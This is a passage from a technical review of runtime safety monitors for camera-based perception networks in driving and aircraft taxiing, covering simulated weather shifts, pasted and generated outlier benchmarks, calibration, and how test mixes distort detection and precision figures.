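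The monitor converts each novelty score into a p-value, the share of held-back nominal images with a score at least as high. In familiar conditions, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In unfamiliar ones, many lie close to 0. To combine them, the monitor multiplies terms of the form

ε·p^(ε − 1)

and averages the product over all ε between 0 and 1. The effect is easy to see with ε fixed at 0.5, where each term is 0.5/√p. Ten p-values of 0.01 multiply to nearly 10 million, and ten of 0.5 multiply to about 0.03. One odd image therefore has little influence, but a run of them soon triggers the alarm. To collect evidence faster, one version of the monitor uses an autoencoder to generate several similar images for every camera frame and computes a p-value for each.

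In 200 simulated episodes, 92 of them with heavier rain than in training, the monitor raised very few false alarms and responded in less than a second. Even a delay of a second can matter, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. In *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021), a follow-up with the same braking task, the obstacles in the training data are at most 50 metres away.

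However, the precipitation setting alone determined which episodes counted as unfamiliar, so the result shows that the monitor detects heavier rain but is weaker evidence that it detects dangerous estimates.

### Time of day and cloud cover in X-Plane

Researchers who test camera-based taxiing mostly use X-Plane, a flight simulator also used for pilot training. A typical system is TaxiNet, a network that uses images of the runway from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. In the simulator, the time of day changes the sun's position and the shadows, and the cloud setting changes how strong the shadows are.

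*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that TaxiNet kept to the centreline in almost all late-morning runs but consistently failed to in the early morning. Brightness did not explain the difference, since the network did very well at noon. To find the cause, the study varied the time of day under three cloud types and compared images with and without shadows.

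Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, used simulated changes in lighting and weather to generate training data for a monitor. They combined two times of day (9 am and 9 pm), two sky conditions (clear and overcast) and three runways to get 12 conditions. For each condition, they rendered the view from a 101 × 101 × 101 grid of aircraft states, which varied the aircraft's sideways position, its position along the runway and its heading. They then recorded how TaxiNet would make the aircraft steer at each point. This takes about a million images per condition, too many to collect in practice on a real runway.

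They used these steering commands to compute every starting state from which the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds. They labelled an image unsafe if its state was in this set and trained a classifier on 240,000 labelled images. Unlike SelfOracle, this monitor therefore learns from simulated failures.

They tested the monitor at 5 pm on the same three runways and at two new airports. It caught between 90% and 97% of unsafe images, with the lowest figure at one of the new airports. It also detected a difference between day and night. Near the runway's edge, TaxiNet could fail by day but succeed from the same position at night, because the runway lights helped it. A monitor that treated darkness as dangerous would flag the safe night images there and miss the unsafe daytime ones.

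Catching unsafe images did not prevent most of the failures, however. When Gupta and colleagues let the alarms slow the aircraft in one test condition, the share of starting states from which it left the runway fell only from 25.8% to 18.2%. Weak braking may partly explain this. Each alarm reduced the speed by 0.01 m/s, so at 25 images per second, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop even if every image raised an alarm.

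In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) gave the monitor's alarm a stronger response by making the controller always keep a safe stop available. They trained a perception network and an autoencoder on morning images with clear skies. Runs started in clear weather, and rain, snow or darkness could later reduce visibility. In one set of 20 runs without the monitor, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway every time.

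They set the threshold using failures. In 100 calibration runs, they noted the autoencoder's score at the first moment when the position estimate was off by more than 1.3 m or the heading by more than 7°. They then chose a threshold that nearly all of these scores exceeded. If the new runs come from the same mix of conditions, the probability of missing an error is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1)

where δ is the share of misses the engineers accept and n is the number of calibration runs that contained an error. A limit of 5% therefore requires at least 20 runs with errors.

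In 900 further runs, the miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a miss-rate limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the stopped aircraft would have failed without the alarm. This is good evidence that an ordinary autoencoder can be a useful monitor if engineers can calibrate it on errors from the conditions in which it will be used.

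Failure rates from different taxiing studies are hard to compare because the studies set different limits for failure. Sinha and colleagues allow the aircraft to stray up to 6 m on either side of the centreline. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), which tests monitors that forecast safety measures over time, sets its limits at 5 m and 5°.

### Why single-frame errors predict driving failures poorly

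An offline test compares a network's outputs on recorded images with the correct answers, and takes fewer resources than a closed-loop test. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two networks with the same offline error can differ greatly in how well they drive.

Part of the reason is that offline averages ignore the order of errors. Suppose the lane-keeping car's controller removes a tenth of the measured offset at every frame. If y is the true offset and e the network's error, then

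yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 0.1(yₜ + eₜ)

If the network is always 60 cm off in the same direction, the car settles 60 cm from the lane centre. If the error alternates between 60 cm left and 60 cm right, its average size is the same, but the car stays within about 3 cm of the centre. Even a steady error of 25 cm, which is within the tolerance on every frame, moves the car further than the alternating error does.

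Errors can also lead to more errors. The network is trained on recordings of good human drivers, which mostly show the road from near the lane centre. If a mistake carries the car towards the verge, the network gets views that were rare in its training data, and its next estimates may be worse. An offline test never includes these views, because the recording follows the human driver's path.

When Gupta and colleagues labelled images by the size of TaxiNet's error, the labels didn't always match whether the aircraft was safe. The aircraft taxied safely from some states with a large error and left the runway from some with a small error. Changing the error threshold didn't solve the problem. Disagreement among five copies of TaxiNet was also an unreliable signal, since the copies sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and sometimes disagreed where the aircraft was safe. This is a reason for caution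 about the strong results for ensembles in the Udacity simulator.

Single-frame labels test whether a monitor detects perception errors, while labels from closed-loop runs test whether it detects danger. A monitor can do well on one test and badly on the other. Closed-loop labels also depend on the controller, so a new controller can turn a harmless error into a crash even if the network and the monitor stay the same.

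Offline tests are still attractive because they can use real images. Codevilla and colleagues found that choosing suitable validation data and a suitable error measure made offline results considerably more informative. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes another measure for recorded data and notes that earlier work compared offline results with driving almost only in simplistic settings.

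### What rendered images leave out

Game engines simplify how light behaves to draw many images per second. The weather in the SelfOracle study consists of particles and changes in brightness. Its strength is set in particles per second, which has no fixed relation to visibility in metres. Real rain also leaves a reflective film on the asphalt and drops on the lens. At dusk, a real camera lengthens its exposure, which blurs moving objects, and amplifies the signal, which adds noise. A simulator without these effects could make the test too easy for the network, and rendering artefacts could make it too easy for the monitor, as they can in artificial fog.

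The small number of roads is a separate problem. SelfOracle's autoencoders were trained on normal laps of the test tracks, so the nominal false-alarm rate of 4.6% applies to familiar roads, and an unfamiliar road in perfect weather could easily produce more alarms. Repeated laps also make the 526 anomalous windows less informative than they look, because several cars may have crashed at the same bend for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues did test on new runways, and one had yellow lines that caused TaxiNet to fail. Their monitor often missed these failures because no training runway had yellow lines.

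The threshold may not suit a real camera either. In Stocco and colleagues' worked example, the threshold is near 0.065. If the finer texture and noise of real images added 0.02 to every reconstruction error, the false-alarm rate in normal conditions would rise from 1% to about 23%.

Engineers can fix this by resetting the threshold on real clear-weather images, which are easy to collect. But the catch rate measured in the simulator doesn't apply at the new threshold, and measuring it again requires real failures. Sinha and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit. Their full formula adds a term for any difference between the calibration runs and actual operation, and nobody knows how large that term is when a monitor calibrated on simulated runs is used on a real runway.

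Some failures may stem from one simulator's graphics or vehicle model. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs the same test in three simulators and treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. A monitor test could use the same filter. It would not remove failures caused by a simplification that all three simulators share, which only a comparison with a physical vehicle can reveal.

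## Generated and pasted outliers

Fog and darkness change how a scene looks, whereas an outlier is an object the perception network has no class for, such as a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. Researchers make artificial outliers with methods ranging from random pixels to image generators.

Most of the tests below concern segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road, car or sky to every pixel. The monitor gives each pixel a novelty score, and ideally the sofa's pixels score high and all others low. Results are usually summarized by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an outlier, and AP averages it over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the outlier pixels. Random scoring gives an AP equal to the outliers' share of all pixels, so a given AP is harder to reach when the objects are small.

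### Noise images and unrelated photographs

Noise needs no input. A program draws every pixel value at random, and the output looks like static on an old television.

Unrelated datasets take little more work to use. The tester takes images that show none of the network's classes and labels them all unfamiliar. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists the usual choices for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. "Near" outliers come from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things. "Far" outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures or pictures of places. Telling handwritten digits from photographs of lorries is a very easy test for a monitor.

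Images from another collection also differ from the nominal ones in more than their subject. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that even test sets whose makers inspected every image take their outliers from other collections, which may add a covariate shift that a detector can exploit. It takes its own outliers from ImageNet's validation set, where an earlier relabelling found that 2,597 of the 50,000 images fitted none of the 1,000 classes. Those images also distort ordinary tests, because if a test treats the whole set as nominal, correctly flagging one of them counts as a false alarm.

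### Objects pasted into street scenes

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) put objects from Pascal VOC into street scenes from Cityscapes. Pascal VOC is a general photograph collection that includes the outline of each object. They used twelve classes that Cityscapes lacks, including sheep, boats and sofas.

The program that generates Fishyscapes Static discards objects that are very small or cut off by the photograph's border. It gives each remaining object a random size and position, anywhere except on the camera car itself. It places mammals more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. The program adjusts the object to match the look of Cityscapes and adds artificial fog to the background of some images, which stops anyone from finding the object by comparing the image with the published original. It outputs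 the image and a mask that marks the object's pixels. The dataset has 30 public images and 1,000 hidden ones.

A companion dataset, Fishyscapes Web, uses objects from recent web images and was designed to change every three months. Fishyscapes Lost and Found contains real photographs, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, of small objects that people had placed on roads and in car parks. It has 100 public and 275 hidden images. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that all the underlying photographs were taken in clear daytime weather.

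### Objects placed in a simulator

A simulator can render the strange object and the street together, so both have the same lighting and weather. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced StreetHazards, which uses CARLA to combine simulated towns with objects from a library of 3D models and produce images with an exact label for every pixel. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021) reports that the dataset has 5,125 training images, 1,031 validation images without anomalies and 1,500 test images with objects from a set of 250. The training and test images show different towns, so an unfamiliar street may cause a false alarm.

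Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used CARLA in *SDAC*, but with separate test sets for different kinds of difficulty. Their 1,861 training images show cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles in clear weather. One test set adds trucks and buses, and another adds boxes, traffic cones and other small obstacles. Other sets show familiar objects in rain and fog, or accident scenes.

On the unfamiliar objects, the monitor SML, which uses the segmentation network's raw class scores, reached an AUROC of 0.869 for trucks and buses and 0.890 for obstacles. At the threshold that caught 95% of outlier pixels, it also flagged 76% and 73% of the other pixels. A second monitor, PEBAL, which had additional training with objects from the photograph collection COCO, reduced these false-alarm rates to 18% and 23%.

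### Outliers without images

Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) generates outliers as feature vectors instead of images. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its class.

For each familiar class k, VOS takes the features of 1,000 training objects and computes their mean μₖ. It also computes a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary together. It then draws random feature lists v from a normal distribution with this mean and covariance and keeps those whose probability density is below a small limit ε. In practice, Du and colleagues draw 10,000 lists per class and keep the least likely one, which is the one with the largest

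d² = (v − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μₖ)

Here d is the distance from the class mean in standard deviations. With a single feature, the furthest of 10,000 draws lies about four standard deviations from the mean. With 1,000 features, a typical draw lies about 32 standard deviations away, and the furthest is only about 8% further. The virtual outliers therefore lie close to the familiar class, which suits the aim of drawing a tight boundary around it.

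During training, a small additional network learns to separate virtual outliers from real objects. Its input is the energy

E = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

where fₖ is the detector's raw score for class k and the sum runs over all classes. (In this formula, Σ is a sum and not the covariance.) The energy is low when at least one class fits well. For object detectors, Du and colleagues also let the training adjust the weight of each class in this sum.

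VOS provides training data but not a complete test, because a list of features cannot show how the detector would process a picture of a moose. Du and colleagues tested the detector on real photographs that contained none of the familiar classes. With Pascal VOC as the training set and COCO as the source of test outliers, VOS had an AUROC of 0.887. Training with images from an older kind of generator gave 0.837, random noise in place of features gave 0.860, and real outlier photographs gave 0.902. VOS did almost as well as real outliers but beat random noise by less than three points.

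A detector trained on driving scenes still accepted 44% of unfamiliar COCO objects at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. This rate covers only objects the detector had drawn a box around. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) notes that object detectors may silently miss unknown objects, and that a score attached to existing boxes cannot recover them. The benchmark *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) therefore also counts overlooked objects.

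### Objects from image generators

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, start with a street photograph and the name of an object. One network finds the road, and the program picks a patch of random size on it. Stable Diffusion, a generator that makes images from text, repaints the patch with a prompt such as "A good photo of" the object. The first network then outlines the new object, or rejects the image if it cannot find one. Finally, the program combines the original image x with the repainted one x̃:

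x_new = (1 − m)·x + m·x̃

The mask m is 1 inside the object and falls smoothly to 0 around it. This restores details that the generator changed by accident, including lane markings, but keeps some of the shadow next to the object.

De Jorge and colleagues used a generator to add objects from the same 25 classes to scenes from Cityscapes, IDD (Indian roads) and ACDC (which includes night and bad weather). The AP of Mask2Anomaly, a monitor trained with pasted objects, was 93.9% on Cityscapes, 85.5% on IDD and 72.8% on ACDC. The monitor gave the added objects high anomaly scores in all three datasets, but it also gave high scores to some familiar parts of the unfamiliar scenes, such as the night sky. They argue that outlier tests should therefore use scenes like those in training. Such tests isolate the effect of the object, but they leave out the night drives on which many false alarms would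 occur.

### Detecting the edit instead of the object

A sofa pasted into a street image differs from its surroundings in more than object type. For example, its outline may be too crisp, or its light may come from an indoor lamp. A monitor can score well by responding to these differences, as it can with the artefacts in artificial fog, but a real sofa on the road would lack them.

Such traces can matter even when they aren't visible. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) found that subtle artefacts at the edges of pasted objects substantially weakened detectors trained on them. Simulated objects have no seam, but 3D models from an outside library may have finer or coarser textures than the rest of the simulated town. Generated objects can have odd colours or missing parts, and *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which also added generated objects to Cityscapes, relied on people to filter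 out the flawed ones.

Results on Fishyscapes Web suggest how much the processing matters. Between the March and June 2019 editions, Blum and colleagues changed the colour matching and added motion blur, position-dependent blur and glow. The AP of their best feature-density monitor fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while that of a network with an extra class for anything outside the Cityscapes classes rose from 52.9% to 56.8%. The June edition also had new objects, so the processing may not explain the whole change, but Blum and colleagues cite it as a sign that feature-density monitors are sensitive to visual appearance.

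The Fishyscapes program blends pasted objects into the scene by softening their outlines and matching brightness and colour. It omits corrections to shadows and lighting that would need a 3D model of the object. More processing can also make the images worse. When de Jorge and colleagues passed finished images through a generator again to unify them, people saw no significant improvement in 71% of cases and new artefacts in 25%.

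A better control is to insert familiar objects in the same way. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 pasted sofas, 70 of 100 pasted cars and 5 of 100 cars already in the photographs. Pasting alone accounts for most of the sofa alarms, and being unfamiliar adds only 20. De Jorge and colleagues put generated cars and people into their test images for this reason, and credit the precaution to Fishyscapes. A monitor that responds to the generator's style flags these objects too, which lowers its precision.

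### Pasted objects and Lost and Found

Real photographs provide another check, and Blum and colleagues included Lost and Found partly to expose methods that detect image editing. These are some of their results on the hidden images:

| Score | AP, pasted objects | AP, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature density, several layers | 62.1% | 4.3% |
| Dropout, spread over repeated runs | 48.7% | 9.8% |
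| Extra class for unknown things | 45.0% | 10.3% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 44.0% | 3.5% |
| Dirichlet network | 31.3% | 34.3% |
| Highest class probability | 12.9% | 1.8% |

The methods ranked differently on real objects, especially at the top. The best method on pasted objects came fifth of eleven on real ones, and the Dirichlet network, which is trained to give undecided outputs for unknown things, rose from seventh to first. Its lead depends on the measure, since at the threshold that caught 95% of real outlier pixels, it also flagged 47% of the other pixels, compared with 22% for the extra-class method. Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation between pasted and real results is about 0.65, so the pasted test partly separated weak methods from strong ones.

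The drop in the scores themselves is less informative, because almost any method gets a lower AP on Lost and Found, where outliers make up only 0.3% of the pixels, compared with 2.5% in the pasted set.

Newer monitors score far higher, but their ranking still changes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compares its own method with twelve others on the public images. The method looks for gaps in the area the network labels as road and checks each gap against text descriptions of familiar and unexpected objects.

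| Method | Trained with outliers | AP, pasted objects | AP, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 95.2% | 69.4% |
| RPL+CoroCL | Yes | 92.5% | 70.6% |
| PEBAL | Yes | 92.1% | 58.8% |
| RbA, outlier version | Yes | 75.5% | 70.8% |
| Road gaps with text prompts | No | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| RbA, standard version | No | 59.1% | 61.0% |
| Highest class probability | No | 14.2% | 6.0% |

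The method that ranked first on real objects ranked eighth of thirteen on pasted ones, and the rank correlation is again about 0.66. The difference may come from where the objects appear rather than from other methods detecting paste edges. The real objects, from Lost and Found, lie on the ground, where searching for gaps in the road works well, while the pasted set also includes birds and aeroplanes in the sky.

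The exact order is not very reliable anyway, because the pasted column is based on 30 images and results vary between papers. Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 69.4% on Lost and Found in Yan and Elger's list and 64.5% in de Jorge and colleagues' table. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which builds on Mask2Anomaly, apparently measured 46.0% before its changes and 69.5% after. On pasted objects, the same changes raised the AUROC by only 0.4 points, to 98.7%, which suggests the pasted test has become too easy to show much improvement. A method can also do well on both sets. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 95.3% on pasted objects and 93.1% on Lost and Found, which would put it first in both columns.

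### Training outliers and test outliers

The six outlier-trained methods in Yan and Elger's comparison took the top six places on Fishyscapes Static, a test made by pasting Pascal objects into Cityscapes scenes. Their training, called outlier exposure, typically pastes COCO objects into Cityscapes scenes and teaches the network to give those objects high novelty scores. The training and test objects come from different collections but are pasted in much the same way. Yan and Elger attribute the methods' dominance on this test to its synthetic nature.

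In the extreme case, every generated object carries a faint trace of the generator, and a monitor learns to detect only that trace. Its AUROC would be 1 for outliers from the same generator and 0.5 for real ones.

De Jorge and colleagues' results give a partial measure of this effect. They trained one version of a monitor called RPL with pasted COCO objects and another with generated objects of the same classes, then tested both on generated and real outliers. Two of the real test sets come from *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark without synthetic images.

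| Test images | AP, pasted training outliers | AP, generated training outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, in Cityscapes | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Generated, in IDD | 78.7% | 90.0% |
| Generated, in ACDC | 65.4% | 81.2% |
| Real, Lost and Found | 58.4% | 69.2% |
| Real, RoadAnomaly | 59.2% | 64.2% |
| Real, SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| Real, SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies | 78.3% | 68.0% |

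Switching to generated training outliers improved results by 11 points on average on tests from the same generator, but by less than one point on real photographs. Someone with only the generated tests would have greatly overestimated the benefit. For Mask2Anomaly, however, the same switch gained between one and two points on average on both kinds of test, so this inflation is not inevitable.

Using different objects for training and testing is therefore not enough if the editing method stays the same. Blum and colleagues published only 30 of their images, with separate objects, and kept the rest hidden, partly so that nobody could learn their pasting method. Comparisons on the public images lose much of that protection. The problem will probably grow as image generators become a common source of training outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier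 Exposure*, for instance, trains detectors with objects that Stable Diffusion draws in place of familiar ones. A fair test of such a detector needs real photographs, or at least images from a different generator.

### Familiar objects that the network misses

A network can also fail on classes it was trained on. If low sun shines into the camera, for example, the network may label an ordinary car as road. An outlier test doesn't measure whether a monitor catches this error, because the car isn't an outlier. Fishyscapes counts every pixel of a familiar class as a negative, so an alarm on the missed car would count as a false positive. Blum and colleagues also removed the Lost and Found sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes has classes for both, even though failing to detect a child on the road would be among the worst possible perception errors.

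Such errors can be large on SDAC's other test sets. The regions that one segmentation network labelled as cars overlapped with the true ones by 94.3% in clear weather and 15.4% in simulated rain and fog. For people, the overlap fell from 83.7% to 71.9% in bad weather and to 2.1% in accident scenes, where a person lies on the road. The training images showed people only standing. Gong and colleagues found that average novelty scores were clearly different in rain and fog, but an average over the whole image does not show whether the missed cars had high scores.

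Blum and colleagues also tested some of their monitors on ordinary labelling errors, using photographs of fog and other difficult street scenes. Two of the scores are easy to compare because they came from the same unmodified network. On pasted objects, the distance to the nearest training features had an AP of 44.0%, far above the 12.9% for the highest class probability. On the network's own errors, the two were nearly equal, at 68.0% and 67.4%.

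## How the mix of test shifts sets a monitor's score

A monitor detects some kinds of failure more often than others, and papers usually combine these detection rates into a single figure. That figure depends on how many failures of each kind the test contains, which the test's designer chooses. On real roads, the mix depends on the weather, the traffic and the state of the cameras.

### The detection rate as a weighted average

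Suppose a monitor catches a share r_c of the errors that occur in condition c, such as fog, and this condition accounts for a share w_c of all errors. The overall detection rate is then

R = Σ w_c r_c

where the weights w_c add up to 1. Here is an invented example for the lane-keeping car:

| Condition | Errors caught | Share of test errors | Share of field errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 95% | One third | 5% |
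| Blur | 90% | One third | 15% |
| Fog | 40% | One third | 30% |
| Glare from a low sun | 10% | None | 50% |

In the test, R is (95 + 90 + 40)/3 = 75%. In the field, it is 0.05 × 95 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.50 × 10, or about 35%. The monitor's performance on any given condition is the same in both calculations. Adding glare to the test with the same weight as the other conditions would lower the test R only to 59%, so covering every condition isn't enough if the weights are wrong.

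Tests still need to cover every threat that a safety analysis identifies, as Ferreira and colleagues recommend, because a monitor's ability to detect errors may vary from one threat to the next. If the engineers knew the field shares but had never tested glare, they could only narrow R to a range. The errors caught in noise, blur and fog make up about 30% of all field errors, and glare causes another 50%, so R could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

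Each corruption's weight in the monitor's score is its share of the errors, which can differ greatly from its share of the images. Suppose the test has 1,000 frames each of noise, blur and fog, and the network is wrong on 600, 300 and 100 of them. The monitor then catches 570, 270 and 40 errors, or 88% of the total. A test with equal numbers of frames per corruption therefore gives the most weight to the corruptions that cause the most errors.

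For the same reason, weather records alone can't supply the field weights. An engineer needs to know both how often a condition occurs and the network's error rate in it. If glare occurs in only 2% of frames, but the network is wrong on 2.5% of those frames and on 0.1% of frames overall, then glare frames account for half of all errors.

The monitor in the example catches at least 10% of errors under any mix of the tested conditions, because its overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in each condition, and the lowest of those is 10%. This assumes that its rate in each condition is the same on the road as in the test.

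### False alarms when errors are rare

The share of frames that contain an error matters too. If this share is π and the monitor raises an alarm on a share F of correct outputs, its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose F is 5% and half of 10,000 test frames contain an error. With R at 75%, the monitor catches 3,750 errors and raises 250 false alarms, so its precision is 94%. In the field, perhaps one frame in 1,000 contains an error. Among 100,000 frames, the monitor would catch about 35 of the 100 errors and raise 4,995 false alarms, for a precision of 0.7%.

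Most of this drop occurs because errors are rare. If the monitor still caught 75% of them in the field, its precision would be only 1.5%. At the field detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.035% for half of the monitor's alarms to be correct.

The false-alarm rate F is also a weighted average, taken over the correct outputs. A monitor might raise an alarm on 5% of correct outputs in clear weather and on 45% of those in thin haze, where the network still performs well. If haze accounts for a fifth of the correct outputs, F is 13%. If all the negative test cases came from clear weather, F would be 5%.

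AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on π, which makes it easier to compare datasets with different error rates, but they do depend on the mix of conditions. Readers also cannot tell from either measure that most field alarms will be false. Average precision and F1, a score that combines precision with the detection rate, change with π, so their values on a test with many errors are a poor guide to their values on the road.

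### Strong corruptions and detectors of change

The detection rate for fog is also an average over fogs of different densities, so it depends on which severity levels are tested. When the corruption is strong, nearly every changed image produces an error, so a monitor that only responds to change appears to be good at detecting errors.

Guérin and colleagues report the network's accuracy at three strengths of brightening, so their experiment can show the size of this effect. The table again assumes a perfect change detector and equal numbers of original and brightened images. The last three columns follow from the accuracies shown and the network's 93.7% accuracy on the original images.

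| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy | Errors caught | Correct alarms | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% | 0.81 |

The detector is the same in every row and has no information about which outputs are wrong. Its AUROC rises by 0.16 only because the images are brighter.

Comparing right and wrong outputs at a single severity level removes this effect. The detector gives every image with a brightness factor of 3 the same score, so its AUROC for errors among them is 0.5, or chance. A monitor with an AUROC well above 0.5 within a level must be using something besides the presence of brightening.

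How much a corruption lowers accuracy also depends on the network. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) tested monitors, which they call supervisors, on four image-classification tasks. They used a ready-made corrupted set for handwritten digits and effects from Hendrycks for the other tasks. The Hendrycks effects reduced average accuracy from 74% to 50% for eight ImageNet networks, but only from 79% to 78% for a network that recognises traffic signs. If a monitor flagged every corrupted image, the outputs it rejected would be correct about half the time for ImageNet and 78% of the time for traffic signs.

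### A flawless change detector in 54 tests

The full experiment by Guérin and colleagues covers many more shifts than brightness. They started from three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers. For each collection, they prepared nine changed test sets:

- three with images of unfamiliar classes, taken from other collections;
- three with covariate shifts, namely brightening, blur and coarser pixels;
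- three with adversarial attacks, which are small alterations computed to make a network fail.

Testing two network designs on each of these 27 sets gave the 54 combinations. In most of them, the flawless change detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It flagged every changed image, so all the errors it missed were on ordinary images.

The percentages depend on the test's design. Guérin and colleagues used one strength for each covariate shift, with a brightness factor of 3, and the table above suggests that the results might have been different at 2 or 4. The proportion of unfamiliar images has an even larger effect. If a network is wrong on 6.3% of ordinary images, a flawless novelty detector catches 94% of the errors when half of all images show an unfamiliar object, but less than 2% when one in 1,000 does, because nearly all the errors then occur on ordinary images. The experiment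 may well be too favourable to novelty detection for a car that rarely meets unfamiliar objects, such as a sofa, on the road.

Errors on ordinary images should therefore be weighted separately. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study networks that find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They propose a division of monitoring that can account for these errors, with three tasks: checking that the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, detecting images unlike the training data, and detecting abnormal behaviour of the network itself. A separate detection rate for the errors under each task would show whether a monitor scores well only because of the unfamiliar images.

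Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including a class-probability score, a distance in feature space, and Outside-the-Box, which raises an alarm when an image's features fall outside boxes drawn around those of the training images. For each pair of monitors, they tested whether one was consistently better across the 54 combinations. The results differed between detecting changed inputs and detecting errors. Outside-the-Box, for example, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching changed images. They conclude that tests of change detection are not a reliable way to choose a monitor for catching errors.

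*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to set a monitor's threshold, also judges monitors by errors instead of changed inputs.

Two features of the comparison limit how well its results apply to real use. Adversarial attacks make up a third of the combinations, and each combination counts equally. Five of the six monitors need a threshold, and the researchers used the threshold that gave the best F1. When a test contains many errors, a fairly low threshold can give the best F1, but with one error per 1,000 frames, most alarms at that threshold could be false.

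### Whether the best monitor stays the best

A change of mix can also reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose a second monitor for the lane-keeping car catches 70% of errors in fog and 60% in each of the other conditions. Its overall rate is 63% in both the test and the field. The first monitor does better in the test, where it catches 75%, but much worse in the field, where it catches only 35%. One monitor is guaranteed to be at least as good as another under every mix only if it is at least as good in every condition.

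Real monitors often differ in this way. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, tested 16 supervisors on four kinds of difficult image. Besides corrupted and adversarial images, they used invalid ones, such as a picture of clothing shown to a network that reads digits, and ambiguous ones, such as a shape that could be a 3 or an 8. A road might offer a similar ambiguity at roadworks where old and new lane markings are both visible. These are some of the AUROCs for telling such images from normal ones:

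| Score | Ambiguous digits | Adversarial digits | Corrupted digits | Clothing shown to a digit network | Digits shown to a clothing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (how evenly the class probabilities are spread) | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble of 20, average probability | 0.97 | Not tested | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis distance in feature space | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
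| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Entropy is excellent on ambiguous digits and mediocre on the rest. The distance score does nearly the opposite, and its score of 0.31 on ambiguous digits means it usually rates them as more familiar than normal ones. This is partly by design, because Weiss and colleagues included ambiguous images in the training data to make them familiar. The autoencoder detects clothing perfectly when trained on digits, but detects digits no better than chance when trained on clothing. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on detailed pictures also learns to reconstruct simple ones.

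If the normal images stay the same, AUROC, like R, is a weighted average over the kinds of difficult image. On the three digit tests other than the ambiguous one, the distance score averages 0.93 and entropy averages 0.79. Entropy overtakes the distance score once ambiguous images make up more than about 18% of the difficult ones. A test designer could therefore make either score come out ahead by changing only the mix of difficult images.

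The earlier comparison by Weiss and Tonella found that rankings also change with the task. They ranked 15 uncertainty scores on digits, small photographs and traffic signs, averaging over clean and corrupted images and three thresholds. The share of networks in an ensemble that disagree with the majority did best overall, with an average rank of 2.8. Mutual information, another measure of disagreement in the same ensembles, had an average rank of 2.7 on small photographs and 11.8 on digits.

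Weiss and Tonella nonetheless advise that the choice of supervisor is not critical, because all of them made the accepted outputs more accurate. On corrupted digits, most raised accuracy from 76% to over 95% with a threshold set for 10% false alarms on clean images. But the simplest score, the highest class probability, accepted only 49% of the corrupted digits. Based on the published figures, it rejected about 22 wrong outputs and 29 right ones out of every 100. That might be acceptable for sorting post, but a car that brakes at every rejection would stop far too often.

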